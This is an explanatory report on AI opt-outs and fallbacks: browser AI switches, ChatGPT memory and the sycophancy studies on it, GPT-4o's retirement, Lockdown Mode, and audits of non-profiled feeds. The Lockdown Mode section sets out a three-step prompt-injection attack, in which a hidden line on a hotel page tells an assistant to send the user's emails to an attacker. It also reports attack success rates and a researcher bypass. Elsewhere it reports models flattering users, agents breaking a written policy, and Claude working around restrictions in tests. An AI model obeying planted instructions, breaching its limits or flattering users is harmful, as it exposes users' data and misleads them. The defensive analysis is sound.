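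Kirk recommends that businesses put their requirements in a contract, because a software company can change a setting without breaking any agreement. A contract can require notice before the company adds AI, or give the customer a right to have it disabled. Large businesses can negotiate such terms, but a household with a Family plan has to rely on consumer law. Kirk and several others whom TechTarget interviewed sell AI services or advice, so they have an interest in the subject, but Google's documentation confirms the 48-hour delay.

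### Who the switches protect

These switches reduce fairly modest risks for an individual. Firefox's link previews could misrepresent a page, and the sidebar gives an outside chatbot company whatever the user types into it. People who never use these features already avoid most of that risk. For them, the switch mainly prevents accidental use and saves them from judging each new feature as it arrives. The switch could matter much more if Mozilla later adds agentic functions, because a browser that can send messages or buy things can do more damage than one that suggests names for tab groups.

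Copilot poses a greater risk to people who use it to read or write important documents, since they may act on a wrong summary or send a draft they haven't checked. Turning it off removes these errors from their own work, but not from other people's. If one person in an Outlook email thread turns Copilot off, the others can still use it to summarise that person's messages. A colleague who relies on a wrong summary may then blame the sender for something the sender never wrote. An administrator can prevent this within an organisation, but not when the recipient works somewhere else.

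Turning AI off can even make things worse for other people. When a Firefox user adds an image to a PDF, the browser can suggest a description that screen readers read aloud to blind people. If the user blocks this feature and doesn't write a description, blind readers won't have one.

The switches do even less about harms that depend on how much AI everyone uses, such as the electricity that data centres consume or the amount of misleading AI-written text online. If the 1% of Firefox users who turned everything off had used its AI as much as everyone else, total use in Firefox would fall by 1%, but they probably used it less, so the reduction is probably smaller. Leaving the features off until people ask for them would have a larger effect, because it would also reduce use among people who use AI mainly because they see a button for it.

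## Chatbots without memory

Firefox's switch removes the chatbot from the browser, but people who want to keep using a chatbot can make a smaller change by turning off its memory, so that earlier conversations no longer affect its answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a setting for this and also offers temporary chats that can run without stored information about the user. Some users instead want the predictability of staying on one version of the model. OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users do this with GPT-4o until February 2026.

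### How a chatbot remembers

A chatbot's answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it reads before it replies. Memory usually changes only the text. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user returns, and adds them to the text alongside the new question. Many assistants skip the retrieval step and add the same notes to every conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). If a user mentions being vegetarian, the chatbot can suggest suitable recipes months later.

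ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave things out. Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can also go back to an older form of memory that keeps a list of separate facts, which is easier to check than a changing summary.

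In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from saved facts to all of a user's past conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, people who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out by default. A fallback setting needs to stay in effect through major updates like this one.

### What the off switches leave running

| Choice | What stops | What continues |
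|---|---|---|
| Turning Memory off | ChatGPT no longer personalises answers with remembered information | Past chats stay in the account, and ChatGPT can learn from them again if the user turns Memory back on |
| Turning off only "Reference chat history" | ChatGPT no longer uses past chats, and OpenAI schedules what it learned from them for deletion within 30 days | Saved memories and the chats themselves |
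| Unpersonalised temporary chat | ChatGPT uses no memories, standing instructions or plugins, and saves no new memories | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Personalised temporary chat | ChatGPT saves no new memories | ChatGPT can use existing memories, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |

Temporary chats in ChatGPT no longer always exclude memory. In 2025, OpenAI recommended them to people who did not want to use memory. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users who want a chat without memory now have to choose "Unpersonalized" before their first message and can't change this later. Someone who follows the 2025 advice may therefore get personalised answers without realising it.

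To remove a single fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned the fact, and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

With memory off, the model still reads everything the user has written in the current conversation, so an opinion in the first message can affect the tenth answer. It also keeps the habits it learned in training, including any tendency to agree too readily.

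### Does memory make chatbots agree too much?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about the user makes it worse. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked the study's chatbot whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each.

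The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile based on those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its classifications matched those of the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time.

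| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the full conversations did, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, had more effect than the facts about the student.

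Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the student, because conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised it, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Starting a new chat with these models may therefore reduce sycophancy even if memory is already off.

The students also rated explanations of political topics by Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini. Giving the models the students' conversations did not, on its own, bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. The explanations moved closer, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

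Memory notes can also cause trouble by leaving things out. Bensal and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief, and gave models either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation, and 18% to 41% of the time with the notes. On science and medical questions, the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The researchers attribute the problem mainly to the way the systems extract notes, which can keep the user's claim but drop the assistant's correction. With one of the systems, Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% in conversations where the user had accepted the correction.

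A single remembered sentence can also mislead a model about facts. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added plausible but misleading memories before factual questions. One such memory was that the user had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, the largest drop among the three models tested.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested 14 models and found a smaller average effect. They used 3,298 messages from invented users, written to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a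 long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. This last result conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding, possibly because the two studies used different models and different unrelated conversations.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models and found that personalisation sometimes makes them more independent. Models given a personality profile offered more emotional support. They also challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. Profiles had no systematic effect on sycophancy in factual questions.

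Kelley and Riedl's profiles also did not change how models assigned blame in Reddit dilemmas similar to those Jain and colleagues used. One possible reason is that Kelley and Riedl combined personality traits at random and did not tell the models how to use them, whereas Jain and colleagues based their profiles on real conversations and told the models to personalise. If the instruction explains the difference, a company could reduce sycophancy by changing the instruction while keeping the memory.

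Pulipaka and colleagues report the most alarming figure, a median sycophancy failure rate of about 97% across 18 models, but it doesn't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three answers was bad.

In their test, a filter that let through only memories closely related to the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A filter this strict has almost the same effect as turning memory off.

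None of these researchers tested ChatGPT's own memory switch. Jain and colleagues explain that companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the interface that outside developers use. The evidence suggests that turning memory off would make many models less sycophantic, especially about personal and moral questions, but it could have almost no benefit with some models.

### When memory protects people

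Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone with a particular illness, disability or debt. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the rater gave the advice a 5, or "safe". When the rater was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of low income combined with chronic illness and isolation, the same advice scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

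People who turn memory off can still include such facts in each question. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five details to the questions, which closed only part of the gap. Memory could save vulnerable users from repeating these details, but it probably wouldn't make the advice fully safe either. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts' ratings, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

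Accurate memories can also correct a model's errors. When the user in a stored conversation had been right, the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested corrected 72% to 87% of a model's wrong answers on moral questions and about 40% on science and medical questions.

Memory matters most in a crisis, when a harmless-looking request may follow signs of distress in an earlier chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

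ChatGPT still uses this kind of safety information when memory is turned off. Users therefore can't stop everything from carrying over between chats, but those in danger keep some protection. OpenAI states this exception on its help pages for memory and temporary chats, whereas users of Google's tracking page had to follow a link to learn what the switch did not stop.

A remembered diagnosis can also make a chatbot less helpful. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of AI agents given a short biography of the user that either did or didn't mention a mental health condition. Agents with a biography tended to refuse harmful tasks more often, but mentioning the condition also affected how they handled harmless ones. Someone who has told a chatbot about their depression might therefore find it unnecessarily cautious about ordinary requests.

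People can use memory for some questions and not for others. For example, a person could keep memory on for health questions and use an unpersonalised temporary chat to ask who was right in an argument.

### Parental controls

Parents can turn off ChatGPT's memory for a teenager once their accounts are linked. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists other functions they can turn off, including voice, image generation and a built-in web browser. Parents can set quiet hours too, but these work more like a stop button than a fallback because they block ChatGPT completely at chosen times. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them of a serious safety concern.

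Memory is on by default where it is available. For a parent to turn it off for a teenager, one of them has to send an invitation to link their accounts, the other has to accept it, and the parent then has to change the setting. Each step probably reduces the number of parents who do this. While the accounts are linked, the teenager can't change the settings a parent manages, but can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then tells the parent, who loses both the controls and the safety notifications. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a teenager may be able to continue an old one under the previous settings.

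Neither this page nor OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* gives figures on how many families use the controls or whether they reduce harm. The sycophancy experiments offer only indirect evidence about teenagers, because they used college students or invented users. Turning memory off may make a chatbot less likely to flatter a teenager, but it does nothing about an unhealthy attachment that develops within one long conversation.

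### Fixed versions and automatic routing

A company can still replace the model when memory is off. Developers can avoid unexpected changes by requesting a dated version, such as GPT-4.1 Mini of 14 April 2025, which Jain and colleagues used in their study. The weights of a dated version are supposed to stay the same, so a developer can test it once and expect similar behaviour later. The answers still vary because models usually choose their words partly at random.

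People who use ChatGPT directly have less control. Even when they can select a model, OpenAI may use automatic routing software to decide which model answers a message. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reported that GPT-4o users were upset when a new system began routing sensitive conversations to other models. They could lose the model they had chosen in the conversations where its manner may have mattered most to them.

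OpenAI had a safety reason to prefer its newer models in such conversations. In October 2025, it announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80% (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Users who stay on an old version miss such improvements. A router resembles the monitor in the Simplex architecture, but it has to judge from a few messages whether someone is in distress rather than check a measurable boundary. If it detects distress where there is none, it overrides the user's choice of model for no benefit.

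### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After strong objections, it brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users told the company they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

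On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. It had also added ways to adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models, and said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Low use is weak evidence of low demand here, as with Amazon's figure for on-device speech processing, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If 5% of users paid and OpenAI counted everyone, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. A small percentage can also be many people, since 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000.

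The new controls replaced only part of what users lost, because a warmth setting can make a newer model sound more like GPT-4o but can't reproduce all of GPT-4o's behaviour. The newer models didn't provide much stability either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

There was still a good case for retiring GPT-4o, which The Decoder describes as known for its people-pleasing style. It gave sycophantic answers in 88% of Pulipaka and colleagues' deliberately difficult cases, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. Users' familiarity with GPT-4o did not make it safer. Under the harm formula, keeping people on it could have increased harm, as manual dosing does for many people with insulin pumps.

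But the switch could also cause harm, because some people had become attached to the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026) described users trying to recreate it. Two weeks' notice gave them little time to adjust, although the first withdrawal had shown that the model might not last.

Organisations get somewhat more time. OpenAI moves them to its newest models automatically, but *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that they can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. Developers kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface after it disappeared from ChatGPT. Most of those who had objected used the model through the app, so they could keep it only if they were able to build their own chatbot.

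## ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: an agent without its tools

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits what ChatGPT can do with a user's information. Turning off memory only limits how much of that information it has. Lockdown Mode turns off agentic functions such as visiting live websites, so that attackers can't use them to steal the user's data. ChatGPT still answers questions and works with uploaded files.

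### How a web page could steal someone's email

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI reads, to make it act against its user. Suppose someone has connected their mailbox to an AI assistant and asks it to compare three hotels. An attacker could steal their email in three steps:

1. The assistant opens a hotel website where the attacker has hidden a line of text. The line tells any AI reading the page to copy the user's latest emails and send them to another website.
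2. The model mistakes the line for part of its task and looks up the emails.
3. The assistant contacts the attacker's website through its browsing tool and includes text from the emails in the request.

The user may never notice the attack, because the assistant can still deliver the hotel comparison. In tests for the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 often treated hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the task and carried them out too. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs that contained an attack. On average across the models tested, 19.6% of attacks succeeded.

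Prompt injection works because models read the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an older attack, in which someone enters a database command where a website expects ordinary text. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text. The same solution doesn't work for prompt injection, because ordinary language lacks the strict grammar of database commands and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

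Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, explains that data theft requires a system that can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful, and Lockdown Mode restricts this ability.

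### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI first offered the mode on its plans for large organisations, schools, healthcare providers and teachers, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). On 4 June, it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Personal users turn it on in their security settings. In larger organisations, an administrator assigns it to particular people.

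The table follows the help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* as it stood in early December 2026.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored (cached) copies of pages, which may be out of date or missing |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep research | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers, but users can still upload and generate them |
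| Files | ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, but can still work with files the user uploads |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and coding | Code that ChatGPT writes there can't connect to the internet |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

These restrictions close routes by which data could leave, including some that are not obvious. For example, ChatGPT has to contact a website to display an image from it, and that request can carry stolen data. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* gives this as the reason for restricting images.

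OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic. A deterministic limit is enforced by ordinary code outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. In the hotel example, the stored copy of the page may still contain the hidden line, and the model may still obey it and look for the emails. But when the model tries to contact the attacker's website, the browsing tool has no live connection, so the attack fails at that step.

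Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file from making an answer wrong, as OpenAI acknowledges. The hidden line could make the model recommend that hotel or claim that the other two have closed, and the user would have no warning. A misleading answer might also persuade the user to turn the mode off or to send the data themselves.

Lockdown Mode has most of what a fallback needs. It turns off the risky tools, keeps the chatbot working, and applies to the whole account. A user who needs live browsing can turn the mode off for one chat and leave it on in the others. Meta's old feed, by contrast, cancelled the user's choice each time the app closed.

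Lockdown Mode adds no protection in Codex, which has its own setting for internet access. Developers can use that setting to restrict the agent to a list of approved websites.

### What happens to connected apps

Apps that link ChatGPT to a mailbox, calendar or file store matter most for data theft, because they can both supply private data and send it out. Since June, OpenAI has changed its description of how Lockdown Mode treats these apps.

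At that time, personal users could still use apps that read data ChatGPT had already copied from another service, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Lockdown Mode blocked live access to the service and any action that would change something there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* described the same blocks without exceptions.

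By December, OpenAI had added a condition, and the mode now blocks live access and changes only "when those actions conflict with its security protections". This wording could allow some live access, but it doesn't list the actions that remain possible, so users can't tell in advance what a particular app can do. The section on personal accounts no longer mentions data that ChatGPT has already copied. Finance and shopping features are still unavailable, and the other disabled functions listed have hardly changed.

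In organisations with managed accounts, administrators decide which apps, and which actions within them, people can use in Lockdown Mode. The mode doesn't automatically turn off every app. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable apps they don't trust, and to avoid letting even trusted apps write anything an attacker might see. For example, an app that adds comments to a document could leak data if someone outside the company can open it. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can still supply the data an attacker wants to steal.

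Two employees of different companies can therefore both be in Lockdown Mode but have very different protection. OpenAI does prevent one likely mistake by applying the restriction when an employee has both a Lockdown Mode role that restricts a function and another role that allows it.

### Telling the model to be careful

A developer could keep all the tools and tell the model to ignore instructions in web pages, or to get the user's approval before sending anything. This works only if the model follows the developer's instructions, which the attacker is trying to prevent.

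*NetInjectBench* (2026) measured how much such instructions help agents that manage computer networks. Without any defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the attack scenarios. The rate fell to 25.6% with a safety instruction, to 18.3% with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and to 10% when a model removed suspicious content in a separate pass. These are large improvements, but an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once.

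Models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an airline's customer service agent a written policy whose rules included getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. The agent, which ran on a fairly small open model, broke the policy in 66.3% of the actions that changed something, or 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer could cover several changes. When ordinary code checked each action against rules drawn from the same policy, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed more of its tasks.

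Stronger models also sometimes work around restrictions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had done so in some of its tests.

Attackers can also learn how a defence works and adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of twelve defences that train the model to resist hostile text or try to detect it. The reported attack success rates for most of them had been close to zero, but once attackers adapted, most failed more than 90% of the time. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Repeating a request doesn't get it past a deterministic limit, although an attacker may still find a route that the limit doesn't cover.

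### How much usefulness do restrictions cost?

Researchers often measure this loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks, such as paying bills and sending messages, while some of the data they read contains attacks. The best-known early result came in 2025 from CaMeL, a system that labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Ordinary code checks these labels before a tool runs. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and that none of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. According to Yu and colleagues, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model behind the agent.

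Yu and colleagues compared several other defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same model throughout.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Tool filtering, which removes tools a task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | about 58% |
| Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task and code enforces them | 5.6% | 62.5% |
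| NOMOS, in which code enforces fixed rules from the bank's written policy | 0% | 70.8% |

Two defences that only changed the prompt still let 36.5% and 31.9% of the attacks succeed.

With NOMOS in place, the agent still tried to use the attacker's account number or password in 122 of the 288 attack runs, but the code blocked it every time. One of the NOMOS rules allows payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. In eight other runs, the hidden text led the agent to send money to someone the user had already paid, which the rule permits.

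The same rule causes part of the drop in performance. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill, the code can't distinguish the request from an attack and refuses the payment. The comparison covers just 16 tasks, so the true drop with NOMOS could be anywhere from nothing to about 21 points.

Tool filtering is the closest of these defences to Lockdown Mode, because both take away whole tools, and it reduced the agent's usefulness the most. Checking each payment preserves more of that usefulness, but the code must be able to recognise a legitimate recipient. A bank can use payment history for this, but OpenAI has no comparable record of which websites a ChatGPT user might reasonably want to visit, which may be why Lockdown Mode blocks live browsing altogether.

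Narisetty and colleagues found greater drawbacks when they tested Progent with a small, weak model. Successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent needed about 15 times as many calls to the model per task. An attack they wrote to fool Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they admit it may have been weak. They work for a company that develops this kind of defence, so they had little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

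Other 2026 results suggest that narrow restrictions can cause little disruption to an agent's ordinary work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a defence in the operating system that blocks only the suspicious process or connection, so the agent can look for another way to finish its task. The share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across four models. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defence stopped every attack in its tests. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

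How much usefulness the agent loses depends mostly on how often legitimate tasks need the action the defence blocks. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent can't do this without letting untrusted text trigger an action. A developer could make it ask for approval each time, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Someone using Lockdown Mode may have to add the meeting by hand.

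These experiments did not include Lockdown Mode, so they can't show how much usefulness people would lose by turning it on in ordinary use. The loss would depend on the task. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries would lose almost nothing, while someone who uses ChatGPT to check train times or book restaurants would lose most of what they use it for.

### An outside test of Lockdown Mode

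The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to get data out of ChatGPT even with Lockdown Mode on, and that OpenAI fixed the fault on 18 September 2026. The fault was in another part of the ChatGPT application, not in the model. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the researchers advised organisations to look beyond the model to all the software around it.

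A deterministic limit can therefore fail without the model overriding it, because it works only on routes that its designers know about and have closed properly. OpenAI had warned that risk could remain through apps, unforeseen combinations of functions and new techniques. Engineers can fix such a gap once someone reports it, but nobody has found a reliable way to stop models from following hostile instructions.

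Check Point's work shows that Lockdown Mode could fail, but not how often it prevents theft. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same large set of attacks twice, once with the mode on and once with it off, and count how often data got out.

### Do most users need it?

OpenAI wrote in February that Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users" and described it as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. In June, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

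There is a reasonable case for this, because the mode removes useful functions every day, while most people may never encounter a prompt injection that works. Someone who has connected no apps and mainly asks ChatGPT for recipes has little for an attacker to steal. OpenAI also has other defences that operate with the mode off, including monitoring and checks on web addresses that could carry data out.

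But an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. A hidden instruction on a popular website can reach the assistant of anyone who asks about that page. At the average rate in the *INFUSE* tests, 19.6%, an instruction read by 10,000 assistants would hijack 1,960 of them. The real figure for ChatGPT could be much lower because of its other defences, but a user's fame or occupation would make little difference.

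Ordinary users also discuss their symptoms, taxes and debts with AI assistants, as Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* (2026) notes. In March, Check Point reported that ChatGPT in its normal mode had contained a hidden route to the internet, through which a single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files. Willison argues that if some users need Lockdown Mode, then ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

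OpenAI now describes the danger more cautiously. In June, it stated on its help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", as The Decoder reported. By December, it had replaced this with a statement that prompt injection is a known security risk when an AI processes untrusted content. It still presents Lockdown Mode as a setting for people who handle sensitive data.

For people who leave the mode off, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some functions that connect to the internet. Users see the label when they turn a function on, which makes it more useful than a general warning, but it doesn't block anything. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides its safeguards are good enough for general use.

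The need for Lockdown Mode may depend more on what ChatGPT can reach during a particular conversation than on the person's job. A teacher who connects a mailbox full of messages from parents has more to lose in that chat than an executive asking for help with a speech. The current controls aren't well suited to choosing protection by conversation. OpenAI explains how to turn Lockdown Mode on for a whole account and then off for a single chat, but not how to turn it on for just one. A person who wants protection only when they discuss their health or open their email has to turn on the restrictions for the whole account and remove them chat by chat.

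## How to test whether a fallback is real

Check Point tested Lockdown Mode by trying to get data out of it. Auditors were less demanding in their first audits of the large social networks under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit each year and publish the report. Among other things, the auditors check whether the platform offers a feed without profiling, as Article 38 requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first reports, published in late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

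### What the first auditors did

The auditors followed an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors using these methods inspect documents and settings, interview managers, and either watch staff carry out a procedure or repeat it themselves. This works well for an accounting system, because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a recommender system changes constantly as it learns from new data and engineers try out new versions.

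EY, YouTube's auditor, wrote that it had compared recommendations before and after changing the options and that users' choices influenced them, but it did not report by how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could choose a feed and that the choice was "directly and easily accessible". KPMG, TikTok's auditor, wrote that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked properly throughout the period.

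Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests.

EY's conclusion about Facebook is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam ruling a year later. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that campaigners had already criticised Meta's simpler feed as a "non-sticky" option, but EY did not mention the problem. EY and Meta had agreed by contract that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore copied the text of each article as its criterion and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any. Without deciding what "easily accessible" means, EY was unlikely to conclude that the simpler feed was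 too hard to find.

### Why seeing the option is not enough

Suppose a platform offers a feed of popular videos to people who turn profiling off. An auditor turns it off and sees different videos, but this doesn't prove that profiling has stopped. The platform may have stopped using the person's latest clicks while still using a label such as "football fan" inferred from earlier ones. Solarova and colleagues conclude that the auditors could verify that another mode existed, but not whether it ended profiling or merely used less data.

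A chronological feed is easier to check because anyone can see whether a post is out of order. But the platform could still use profiling to decide which posts to leave out.

Testers also can't rely on the platform's own explanations to tell whether a fallback is real. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study of accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of their videos.

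### What later audit rounds changed

In the second round of reports, published in late 2025, negative opinions on Article 38 fell from 22% to zero, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Of the opinions, 18% were positive with comments, some of them about unclear information for users or weak controls over the underlying systems. KPMG counted the auditors' opinions and did not retest the platforms. It also audits TikTok, so it has an interest in the reputation of these audits.

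KPMG's count also includes no negative opinions on Article 27(3), which the Amsterdam court had found Meta to be breaking. In May 2026, the Irish regulator announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* that it would examine whether Meta complies with this article and with the ban on dark patterns. A favourable audit is therefore weak evidence that people can find the simpler feed and stay in it.

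Some auditors also tolerate some failure. For several duties in Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report 2025* (2025), EY requires a control to work for at least 95% of the period, with errors of no more than 5%. If EY applied the same threshold to a feed without profiling, the feed could fail for 18 days a year and still pass. That may be acceptable for a missing translation of the terms of service, but it matters more to someone who relies on the switch.

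After FTI Consulting criticised X's handling of risks, X rejected its recommendations and hired BDO as its auditor instead (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EU law doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor, and some other audit rules require periodic changes. But in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating, including the ban on dark patterns. Several other large firms also withhold conclusions on provisions under investigation, so their audits don't assess compliance where there is already reason to suspect a problem.

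The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, it should cover more, including new rules that let approved researchers request platforms' non-public data, which could help outsiders check what a switch does. ChatGPT will also need annual audits, because the Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026. It has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

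### A paired-account test

Outsiders can test for profiling without the platform's help by creating accounts that differ only in their viewing history:

1. They create 40 accounts with the same language, country, age and type of device, and make them all follow the same people.
2. They randomly choose 20 accounts to watch football videos for two weeks, while the other 20 watch cooking videos.
3. They switch all 40 to the feed without profiling and record what each one shows during the same hours.
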